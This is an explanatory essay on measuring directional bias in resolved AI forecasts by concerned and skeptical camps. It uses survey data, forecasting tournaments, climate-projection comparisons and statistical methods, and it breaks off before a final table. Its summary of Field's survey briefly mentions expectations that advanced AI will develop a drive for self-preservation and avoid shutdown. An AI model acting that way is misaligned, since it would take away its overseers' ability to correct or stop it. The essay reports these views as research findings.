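# Testing AI risk camps for bias with their resolved predictions

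## Who are the camps, and what would count as bias?

Informed people disagree by factors of a hundred or more about how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to destroy human civilization. Some think it fairly likely that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Others think the chance is close to zero. Each side has come to believe that the other is making a systematic error, either exaggerating the risk or ignoring it. In principle we can test these claims, because people on both sides have also made much shorter-term predictions about AI, and the dates for some of those have passed.

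People in the concerned camp give an AI-caused existential catastrophe this century a substantial probability, typically 10% or more, while those in the skeptical camp give it a very low one, typically under 1%. Anyone in between belongs to neither camp. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists at the ends of the range, Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero.

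To find out what explains the gap, Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Their answers formed two loose clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe generally overstate the risk. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

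The division is real, but the camps overlap. Some 77% of respondents said that researchers should be concerned, and 43% called the risks overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The correlations are also modest. Field defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about correlated at 0.33 with the view that the risks are overstated, so either answer accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. The sharpest contrast was between professions. When asked on a five-point scale whether the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. But the sample held only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that paid for the study. Field also measured agreement with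 statements rather than estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, so the clusters are at best a proxy for the camps.

### Speed, harm and catastrophe

People on both sides tend to conflate three judgments: how fast AI will progress, how much harm it will do in the next few years, and how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe. Someone can hold almost any combination of views on these.

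Skeptics about AI risk can still expect AI to become very capable. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants to follow up on its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that both groups expected AI to outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median skeptic gave this a 90% probability, and the median concerned participant 88%. Their median probabilities of an existential catastrophe by the same year were 0.12% and 20%, respectively.

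The same skeptics also came close to the opposite combination, expecting slow change but grave danger in the long run. Their median answer for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Yet they gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the human population and a collapse in well-being. The concerned group gave 40%. These are medians from separate questions, so it is possible that no participant held both views. One skeptic remarked that people like him consider a 1% risk high.

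People can also expect near-term harm from AI without expecting catastrophe. One of Field's respondents thought the pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically rather than an evil AI destroying humanity. Another listed damage that builds up slowly through fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Both could be right about the next five years whether or not a catastrophe happens decades later. Views on how fast AI will progress don't determine how concerned people are, either. Only 27% of Field's sample agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, so at least half of the sample called for concern about catastrophe without agreeing that current methods are enough.

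Claims of "hype" and "understatement" therefore need to specify what is being overstated or understated. If someone's prediction of when an AI system will pass an exam is two years too early, they have overstated the speed of progress, but the error doesn't show whether they overstated harm. Someone who expected a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks that never came has overstated a harm, but may have judged the speed of progress accurately.

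### Bias, inaccuracy and honest disagreement

Directional bias is a tendency to err repeatedly in the same direction, either too high or too low, and it is different from inaccuracy. Suppose two forecasters each predict the number of AI incidents in ten successive years. The first misses by 10 every year, five times too high and five times too low. The second misses by only 4 every year, but always too high. Only the second is biased, although she is more accurate. It matters whether a camp is biased in this way because readers can correct for a consistent error. They could subtract 4 from each of the second forecaster's predictions, but the first forecaster's errors have no consistent direction to correct for.

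Disagreement doesn't imply that anybody is biased, either. Robert Aumann proved that rational agents who start from identical prior probabilities, and who have common knowledge of one another's rationality and conclusions, cannot end up with different probabilities. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* singles out the assumption of identical priors as doubtful in practice, and it was false of the FRI participants. The skeptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned relied on the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often ended badly for less intelligent ones, as it did for large mammals on most continents when humans came. Two people can reason correctly from those starting points and reach very different probabilities. A record of outcomes can help compare the starting points themselves,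 wherever they lead to different predictions about events that come soon enough to check.

Each camp still has an explanation for why the other would be biased. Skeptics point to the funding and attention that frightening forecasts attract, while the concerned point to professional caution and the fear of sounding alarmist to colleagues. Some of this suspicion appears in the free-text answers to Field's survey. One respondent dismissed the article he had read as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another wrote that the biggest risk is that people rule catastrophe out as impossible.

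Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain the skepticism. Respondents who knew less about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown, were somewhat more likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was weak (0.23 in magnitude), and the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a skeptic could attribute their concern to unfamiliarity too.

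We can infer from people's motives which way they might be tempted to lean, but not whether they did so or what the truth is. For example, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI safety, funded the FRI project, and the foundation's staff helped find the concerned participants. That is a good reason to ask how typical those participants were, but no reason to think that 20% is too high, because the size of the danger does not depend on who funded the estimate. Motives matter most when a reader has to take a forecast on trust, and much less once the outcome is known.

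### The precedent from climate science

Climate science has had a similar dispute, and many of its projections can now be checked. For two decades, people who doubted global warming accused climate scientists of exaggerating it to win research money and media attention. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) checked that accusation against the record, drawing mostly on earlier comparisons of projections with observations. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that sea level would rise by an average of less than 2 mm a year, but the observed rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 mm a year. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than any model in the panel's 2007 report had simulated. Temperatures since 1990 had stayed in the upper part of the projected range. Overestimates, such as the warming projected in the panel's first report, were less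 common.

Brysse and colleagues concluded that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama". Scientists who simply dislike being wrong should predict too high about as often as too low. If their predictions are mostly too low, they may fear raising a false alarm more than they fear underestimating. Brysse and colleagues suggest that this comes from the ordinary ethic of research, which values restraint and detachment, so that an alarming result needs stronger evidence than a dull one. They illustrate this with the panel's treatment of the West Antarctic ice sheet in 2007. Existing models of ice flow had proved unreliable, so the panel did not try to forecast changes in the flow and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea-level rise by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists estimated rises of up to two metres. We won't know whether the panel's range was too low until later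 this century.

The evidence for the reticence thesis is thin. Several of the comparisons drew on overlapping data, and Brysse and colleagues grant that their cases make up a small part of all climate projections. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, called the examples "weak tea". He pointed to scientists who had readily made dramatic predictions, including forecasts of imminent Arctic ice loss based on extending a curve. He also noted that the thesis is hard to refute because reticent scientists will not admit to reticence. The thesis also gives people a way to discount any scientist who contradicts a doomsday mechanism they favour.

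A more systematic reply came from the evaluation of past models. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the warming that followed. Ten agreed with the observations, four ran too warm and three too cool. Some of the misses had little to do with the physics. The middle scenario that James Hansen published in 1988 overshot the later warming by about 54%, largely because it assumed more methane and halocarbons in the air than actually accumulated. After correcting for such differences between assumed and actual influences on the climate, Hausfather and colleagues found 14 of the 17 projections consistent with observation and no evidence of a systematic lean either way. (Schmidt is one of the co-authors, so the two replies are not independent.)

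The two findings are compatible. Hausfather and colleagues tested temperature predictions, where Brysse and colleagues had also found little wrong, and the stronger cases of understatement concerned sea level and ice. A profession can apparently be unbiased about one quantity and too cautious about a related one. If that is true in climate science, where the quantities share the same physics, there is even less reason to expect that a finding about an AI camp's predictions of speed would also apply to its predictions of harm or catastrophe.

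Hansen's overshoot probably has a counterpart in AI. A forecast of harm can fail because people took the danger seriously and acted. Three of the six concerned FRI participants who lowered their estimates of catastrophe said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. If such action prevents a catastrophe, the failed forecast would not show that the forecasters misjudged the underlying hazard.

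The climate comparison had a quantity with a fixed unit and a long run of measurements, and AI has no equivalent. Hausfather and colleagues could use five separate temperature records and follow most projections for twenty years or more. They left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because a decade of data was too short to support many useful conclusions. Most forecasts relevant to the current dispute about AI are less than a decade old. There is no standard way to measure harm from AI, and there are no past existential catastrophes to check forecasts against.

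### Forecasts that can come due, and the people who make them

A forecast is resolved when its outcome is known under rules fixed in advance. This excludes much of what both camps have said in public. Brysse and colleagues describe a case from February 1992, when NASA scientists warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. A mild late winter prevented it, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. The episode is nearly worthless as a test of the scientists' judgment, because "could" is compatible with a chance of 5% or 80%.

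Giving probabilities fixes this, but only over many forecasts. If the scientists had said 30%, one quiet spring would not have proved them wrong, since their forecast gave that outcome a 70% chance. Of fifty independent warnings at 30%, about fifteen should come true. If only three do, the forecasters have been leaning towards alarm, and if thirty do, they have been leaning towards calm. Any test of a camp's bias therefore needs many questions that resolve within a few years. The central question in the FRI project would not work, because its definition of an existential catastrophe included a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, lasting for at least a million years.

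Most of the forecasts in such tests come from superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the FRI study, popularized the term. Domain experts work on the subject itself, and in AI they include groups as different as Field's safety researchers and his industry engineers. These two categories are distinct from the camps but overlap heavily with them. In the FRI project, nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters and all of the concerned participants were domain experts. If one camp forecast AI progress better than the other, the cause might be its view of the risk, the superforecasters' practice at forecasting, or the experts' knowledge of the field.

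## How is directional bias measured from resolved forecasts?

The basic measure is the signed error, the forecast minus the outcome. On a yes/no question the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a forecaster who gave 30% to something that happened has a signed error of 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. If it hadn't happened, her error would have been +0.3. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so an average that stays well away from zero over many questions suggests directional bias. The harder parts are assembling a fair set of forecasts beforehand and judging afterwards how much of the result was luck.

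### From forecasts to a signed error

Analysts should sort people into camps before learning any outcomes, based on what those people say about existential catastrophe rather than on the forecasts under test. Otherwise a skeptic who changes his mind after a run of surprising results could end up in the concerned camp, and his earlier errors would be counted as that camp's. AI Digest's survey about AI progress in 2025 collected the information needed to sort people this way. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that three-quarters of the 421 respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outdo people at every task would lead to something as bad as human extinction. But when Epoch AI compared accuracy within the sample, it grouped respondents by whether they expected such machines by 2030 or later, rather than by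 camp.

The analyst then words every question so that "yes" means more capability or more harm. A 10% forecast that no AI system will pass some test becomes a 90% forecast that one will. Without this step, the forecasts of a camp that always expected too much would be too high on some questions and too low on others, and the errors would cancel. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, had to flip three yes/no questions this way when he checked forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. He also treated "faster" and "less safe" as the same direction. Separate lists for capability and harm are better for the dispute between the camps, because a camp that overestimates one and underestimates the other could have an average error near zero when the two are pooled.

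Both camps' forecasts should also be made at the same time. Dillon took the Metaculus community's prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life, because later predictions drift towards 1% or 99% as the answer becomes obvious.

Here is an invented example with five questions, each about whether AI systems will reach some milestone by the end of the year.

| Question | Outcome | Camp A's forecast | A's signed error | Camp B's forecast | B's signed error |
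|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.7 | +0.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean signed error | | | −0.30 | | +0.10 |
| Brier score | | | 0.31 | | 0.31 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and lower is better. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. But squaring removes the sign of each error. The squared errors add up to 1.55 for both camps, so their Brier scores are identical, although camp A expected too little progress and camp B slightly too much.

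In Dillon's data on 41 yes/no questions about AI developments, the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.2027, almost the same as the 0.2032 expected if its probabilities had been exactly right. Yet its probabilities added up to about 17.5 developments and only 11 happened, a mean signed error of +0.16.

The signed errors of two camps on the same questions are also less independent than they look. Camp A's average forecast was 0.30 and camp B's was 0.70, so their mean signed errors must differ by 0.40 whatever the outcomes are. The outcomes only determine where the two errors fall relative to zero. If one of the three milestones had slipped into the following year, A's mean signed error would have been −0.10 and B's +0.30, and B would have looked like the more biased camp.

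Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is a finer check than mean signed error. The analyst groups forecasts of about 10%, about 20% and so on, and compares each group's stated probability with how often its questions resolved "yes". If a camp gives 10% to half of its questions and 90% to the rest, and half of each group come true, its mean signed error is zero but its calibration is terrible. Calibration takes many forecasts per group to measure, and well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Anyone who had put 60% on all five milestones would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing those that happened from those that didn't. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that calibration can even penalize useful forecasting.

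### Comparing with simple baselines

A signed error of −0.30 is hard to interpret without a simple rule to compare it with. The simplest rule is "no change", which in the example gives each new milestone a probability of zero. It has a mean signed error of −0.60 and a Brier score of 0.60, so both camps beat it easily. However, giving every milestone a 50% probability would have produced a mean signed error of −0.10 and a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than either camp's, so this record is little evidence that either camp had much insight.

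Trend extrapolation assumes that recent change will continue at the same rate. It helps interpret an error as well as judge its size. Suppose that the top score on a test has been rising by 10 points a year and then jumps by 25. A camp that predicted a rise of 10 missed only the acceleration, which could not be seen in the earlier trend, while a camp that predicted a rise of 2 also underestimated the existing rate. These rules are hard to beat. Individual participants in the XPT beat neither of them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

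When scores rise quickly, the accuracy of a "no change" baseline depends heavily on its starting date. When the AI Digest survey opened, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was 55%. OpenAI's o3 model then raised it to 71.7%, and the survey's reference figures changed a few weeks later. The final score for 2025 was 80.9%, so the median forecast of 88% was 7.1 points too high. A "no change" forecast was 25.9 points too low if it started from 55%, but only 9.2 points too low if it started from 71.7%. The median forecast therefore beat the baseline by a wide or narrow margin, depending on which starting score is used.

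### How many questions are there, really?

Camp A might also have been unlucky. Its probabilities imply that 1.5 of the five milestones would happen on average, and three did. If those probabilities were right and the questions are independent, three or more would happen 15% of the time, which is too often for most statisticians to call A biased.

The questions are probably not independent, though, and that weakens the evidence further. If all five milestones depend on the general pace of AI progress, one unexpectedly good year for the field will push all of them towards "yes". Epoch AI observes that scores on the survey's benchmarks are strongly correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability. Five such questions carry less information than five unrelated ones. If the average correlation between the errors is r, then n questions carry as much information about the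 average error as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective sample size is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of questions and r is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, the variance of their average is inversely proportional to n. Correlation makes that variance 1 + (n − 1)r times larger. At r = 0.6, five questions therefore count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. The standard error of Camp A's mean signed error of −0.30 rises from about 0.20 to about 0.35, which is larger than the mean error's magnitude of 0.30.

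Adding questions of the same kind hardly helps. As n grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds 1/r. At r = 0.6, fifty questions count as about 1.6 independent questions, and a thousand count as less than 1.7. Recruiting more forecasters doesn't help either. Five hundred people answering the same five questions give a precise estimate of what their camp believes, but there is still only one set of outcomes to compare it with.

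Even a weak correlation between questions can make a seemingly significant result insignificant. For example, a camp might have a mean signed error of −0.15 on fifty questions, with a standard deviation of 0.45 across individual errors. If the questions are independent, an average at least that far from zero in either direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold for significance. If the correlation is r = 0.1, the fifty questions carry about as much information as 8.5 independent ones, and such a result would occur by chance about a third of the time.

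Dillon's result is fragile for the same reason. If the community's probabilities were right and the questions were independent, there was a 2.5% chance that 11 or fewer of the developments would happen. Dillon cautions that the questions are unlikely to be independent and treats the result as weak evidence. With an average correlation of 0.1, his 41 questions would carry about as much information as eight independent ones, and the 2.5% chance would rise to roughly one in six.

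When the outcomes of different questions are correlated, a forecaster can also get a high score by gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine forecasting American politics two years ahead, when either candidate is equally likely to win the next presidential election. A forecaster who picks a winner and answers every other question as if that candidate had already won will score very well half the time and very badly otherwise. A cautious forecaster who allows for both results will rarely rank first. Similarly, if one AI camp answers every question as though progress will be fast and the other as though it will be slow, one of them will probably have an impressive record after three years, but that record would be weak evidence of skill.

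A related problem arises when people forecast repeatedly. Three-year forecasts made in 2023 and 2024 overlap by two years, so one surprise in those years can make both wrong. The Diebold–Mariano test, a standard way to compare two forecasters, divides the average difference between their scores by its standard error. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that ideal forecasts made k periods ahead can have correlated errors up to k − 1 periods apart, and that the test can account for these correlations. The test does not automatically account for correlation between different questions about the same year, which is the larger problem in the AI record.

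### Forecasts of quantities

Many AI forecasts are about numbers, such as a test score or a company's revenue, and averaging the raw errors would mix percentage points with billions of dollars. A common solution is to compare each outcome with the forecaster's stated range. If someone gives intervals that she thinks each have a 50% chance of containing the answer, about half of the outcomes should fall inside them, a quarter below and a quarter above. If too many fall above, her forecasts tend to be too low. If too many fall on both sides, her intervals are too narrow, which shows overconfidence but not directional bias.

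Dillon found that Metaculus forecasters were much too confident but did not lean in either direction. Only 2 of 16 numerical outcomes fell inside the community's 50% interval, when about eight should have. Eight of the 16 outcomes were on the faster or less safe side of the central prediction, and eight were on the slower or safer side.

When forecasters give a full probability distribution, the analyst can record the percentile at which the actual outcome fell. An outcome at the 90th percentile means the forecaster gave a 90% chance to a lower result. Over many questions, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and they will bunch near the top if forecasts are too low. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, applied this test after reversing the questions on which a lower number meant faster progress, such as those about perplexity, a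 measure of how badly a language model predicts text.

### When a forecaster shades the number on purpose

A consistent lean need not be a mistake, because it can reflect a forecaster's view of which error is worse. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack next year and considers a missed warning three times as bad as a false alarm. To minimize her expected squared error, weighted by how bad each kind of error is, she should multiply the odds by three, from 1:4 to 3:4, and report 43%. A colleague with the same belief who considers a false alarm three times as bad as a missed warning should report 8%. If such attacks do happen 20% of the time, her signed error will average +0.23 and his −0.12.

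Economists call this asymmetric loss, and they have found signs of it among professional forecasters. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) examined 108 forecasters of US output growth who had each answered a quarterly survey at least 20 times. Of these, 90 underpredicted growth on average. Close to 30% failed a conventional test, which assumes that a rational forecaster considers overprediction and underprediction equally bad. When the test allowed one error to be worse than the other, the failure rate fell to about 5%, which is what chance would produce if every forecaster were rational. A modest asymmetry was enough to produce this drop, and in most cases it implied that overpredicting growth was the worse error.

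Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) set out the method in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*. It infers how heavily a forecaster would have to weigh errors in each direction for the forecasts to be rational. Finding weights that fit does not prove that the forecasters had them in mind or deliberately skewed their forecasts. Elliott and colleagues also concede that their tests have little power with so few forecasts from each person, so many irrational forecasters could pass.

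Both AI camps could defend a lean in their forecasts by appealing to asymmetric loss, the idea that an error in one direction does more harm than an error in the other. Concerned people can say that underestimating a catastrophe is the worse error, and skeptics can say that false alarms destroy the credibility of later warnings. A deliberately shaded forecast of 43% misleads a reader as much as a mistaken one, but the difference matters when a camp is accused of poor judgment. The best way to tell shading from error is to collect forecasts under a rule like the Brier score, which gives forecasters a worse expected score if they shade their forecasts. If a camp's lean disappears when its members are scored and returns in their public statements, the shading is probably deliberate.

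### Judging people only on what happened

Lerch and colleagues show that looking for whoever predicted a disaster is a bad way to find good forecasters. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and compared several forecasts. A "perfect" forecaster knew everything predictable about each outcome. An "extremist" knew the same things but added 2.5 to every forecast. Across all outcomes, the perfect forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster missed by 1.35 on average and the extremist by 1.16.

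Extreme outcomes are partly the result of luck that nobody could have predicted, so good forecasts will usually fall short of them, while someone who always predicts calamity will come close. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because skilled forecasters are bound to look bad if the public pays attention only after a calamity. Six Italian scientists faced this danger when a court convicted them of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. They were acquitted three years later. This problem fades when outcomes are highly predictable, but few people would describe AI disasters that way.

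The invented example shows the same thing on a small scale. On the three milestones that happened, camp A's Brier score is 0.46 and camp B's is 0.14, so B looks much better. On the two that did not happen, A looks much better, scoring 0.09 to B's 0.57. A writer who collects AI harms that skeptics failed to predict is using the first set of questions, and one who collects failed predictions of doom is using the second, so each can truthfully report that the other side did badly.

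An analyst can safely select by forecast instead, for example by taking every case where someone gave at least a 70% chance of harm and counting how often the harm followed. This is safe because the set includes the false alarms. Lerch and colleagues also describe scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes but still count the cases where nothing extreme happened. Under these scores, the perfect forecaster ranks first again. In their simulations, though, tests based on such scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at telling good forecasts from bad, so it is usually enough to score all the forecasts with an ordinary score. It is harder to determine whether any score can rank judgments of very rare events.

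### How the choice of questions can decide the result

Analysts can make the same mistake before they score any forecasts. Paleka and colleagues criticize test sets built by turning news reports into questions that someone could have asked earlier. News outlets rarely report things that didn't happen. The questions can also be absurdly specific, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Anyone who builds a list of AI harms from incident reports will have the same problem, since nearly every answer will be "yes" and nearly every forecaster will seem complacent.

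Deadlines cause a less obvious distortion. A question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 had resolved as "no" by 2025, but it could not have resolved as "yes" by then because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. For AI the distortion usually runs the other way. A question about whether AI will cause some disaster by 2040 can resolve as "yes" today but cannot yet resolve as "no". If an analyst includes every question that has resolved so far, such questions will make forecasters look too calm. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the analysis.

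This correction changed the result of Dillon's study. Of 41 questions about when some AI event would happen, seven had resolved, and six of those events came earlier than predicted. The resolved questions made the community seem to expect slower progress than occurred, because the events that will come late had not happened yet. Dillon therefore checked, across all 41 questions, how many events the community had expected by then. It had given 11 of them at least a 25% chance, and its probabilities for those 11 implied at least 5.75 events, but only four had happened. If anything, the community had expected faster progress than occurred, although Dillon notes that one of the missing events arguably should have counted.

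The mix of topics can affect the measured bias even when every question is fair. Prieto analysed 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament commissioned by Open Philanthropy and found no bias overall. When he divided the questions by subject, however, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but chance could explain the difference. A tournament made up mainly of benchmark questions would therefore have shown that forecasters expect too little of AI.

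Some of the questions were also poor measures of AI progress. Prieto points out that the supercomputers in one set mostly run numerical simulations rather than train AI, and that the number of papers published in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Errors on such questions are weak evidence of whether someone overestimates AI.

Measured accuracy can also depend on which questions are selected. After a critic described Metaculus's yes/no AI predictions as close to chance, Mühlbacher and Scoblic, of Metaculus, looked at all of the site's resolved AI forecasts. They found that the predictions clearly beat naive baselines and that the critic's result came from a small subset of the questions. Pooling questions from different fields can hide bias. The XPT's participants underestimated AI progress but overestimated climate technology, so a test that pooled the two might have found no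 bias about technology.

An analyst can guard against much of the bias from question selection by having members of both camps agree that the list of questions is fair and publishing it before any of them resolve. Once they resolve, the analyst can recompute the signed error, leaving out one category at a time. If the sign changes when the benchmark questions are removed, the apparent bias is about benchmarks rather than AI in general.

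## What do tournaments and surveys show about forecasts of AI progress?

In a tournament or survey, everyone answers the same questions at roughly the same time, and nobody can drop a prediction that turned out wrong. The main drawback is that organizers rarely sort participants by camp, so readers have to judge how well other groups, such as experts and superforecasters, represent the camps.

### The 2022 tournament

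The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants and 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress.

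Four measures of AI ability produced the clearest surprises. MATH consists of mathematics contest problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was the year in which an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025. The table shows the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group had given to what happened. The last column is the likelihood ratio, the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

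| Observed result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups gave each of these results less than a 50% chance, and the superforecasters put the odds against the olympiad result at more than 40 to 1.

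Across all 38 questions, though, the experts had no advantage. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. One reason is that the experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was about 0.01 million.

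In both fields, then, the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Perhaps specialists generally expect a lot of change in the technologies they study, and the AI specialists happened to be in a field that was about to speed up. Two fields are too few to tell, but the experts' lead on AI may not be due entirely to their knowledge of it.

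Individual participants' failure to beat simple baselines is less serious than it sounds. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting "no change" works very well for such questions, though it fails badly for a benchmark that is rising quickly. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. These medians may have beaten "no change", but there was no sign that they beat the extrapolated trend.

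### How strongly do the four results favour the experts?

If the four AI results were independent pieces of evidence, we could multiply their likelihood ratios (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7) to get about 65. A reader who started with even odds between the experts' and the superforecasters' views of AI progress would then be more than 98% confident in the experts' view.

The four results are not independent, because general improvements in language models helped with all of them. Three are scores on written tests, and the fourth is from a mathematics competition. If they all measure the same thing, together they provide only about as much evidence as one of them, a ratio between about 2 and 4. The same reader would then be between 69% and 79% confident in the experts' view.

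The truth is probably somewhere in between, and the effective sample size gives a rough estimate. With a correlation of 0.6, four questions count as about 1.4 independent ones. The geometric mean of the ratios in the table is 2.8, and raising it to the power of 1.4 gives a little over 4. This is only a rule of thumb, but it suggests that the four results are modest evidence for the experts' view.

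A likelihood ratio also only compares two views, and here both groups gave probabilities that were too low. Suppose a third forecaster had given each result a 60% chance. If we again treat the results as independent, she would have beaten the experts by a factor of about 65, the same factor by which they beat the superforecasters. The table shows that the experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but it doesn't justify adopting the experts' forecasts.

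Experts and superforecasters are only proxies for the camps. The proxy has some basis, since most of the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2023 project were superforecasters, but many experts are not especially concerned. In May and June 2026, FRI asked a different panel of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median answers of 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Most such catastrophes would fall well short of extinction, so the median expert would probably not belong to the concerned camp. The superforecasters on the panel were slightly more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the experts gave 62%.

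In the XPT, participants' short-run accuracy was nearly uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. The four results are therefore evidence that superforecasters in 2022 expected too little AI progress, but only indirect evidence about skeptics.

### An earlier contest on the same benchmarks

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had already noticed the same pattern. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, through the forecasting company Hypermind. After a year, the scores were far above what the forecasters had thought likely. Steinhardt writes in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that he and the other experts he had talked to also expected too little progress, although none of them had recorded their expectations. He then registered his own forecasts for the following year.

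Steinhardt did better after the first year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists him and the Metaculus community as the best calibrated in the contest. The Hypermind forecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. According to the review, this suggests that machine-learning researchers learned from the first year while superforecasters did not.

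That conclusion is too strong, because Steinhardt made his own forecasts after seeing a year of surprising results but had commissioned the Hypermind forecasts before that year. He also scored his own forecasts. The contest doesn't independently confirm the XPT result either, because both used MATH and MMLU, and Steinhardt included XPT participants among the forecasters he scored.

### A mostly concerned sample forecasts 2025

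AI Digest's survey is a more direct test of the concerned camp, because most of its 421 respondents seem to belong to it. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040. If concerned people exaggerate the speed of AI progress, their forecasts in this survey should have overestimated it.

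The survey covered five benchmarks related to AI research and development. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 1 matches human experts. SWE-bench Verified consists of programming problems, Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, OSWorld tests simple computer use, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems. The last column of the table shows the rise that the median respondent expected divided by the rise that occurred.

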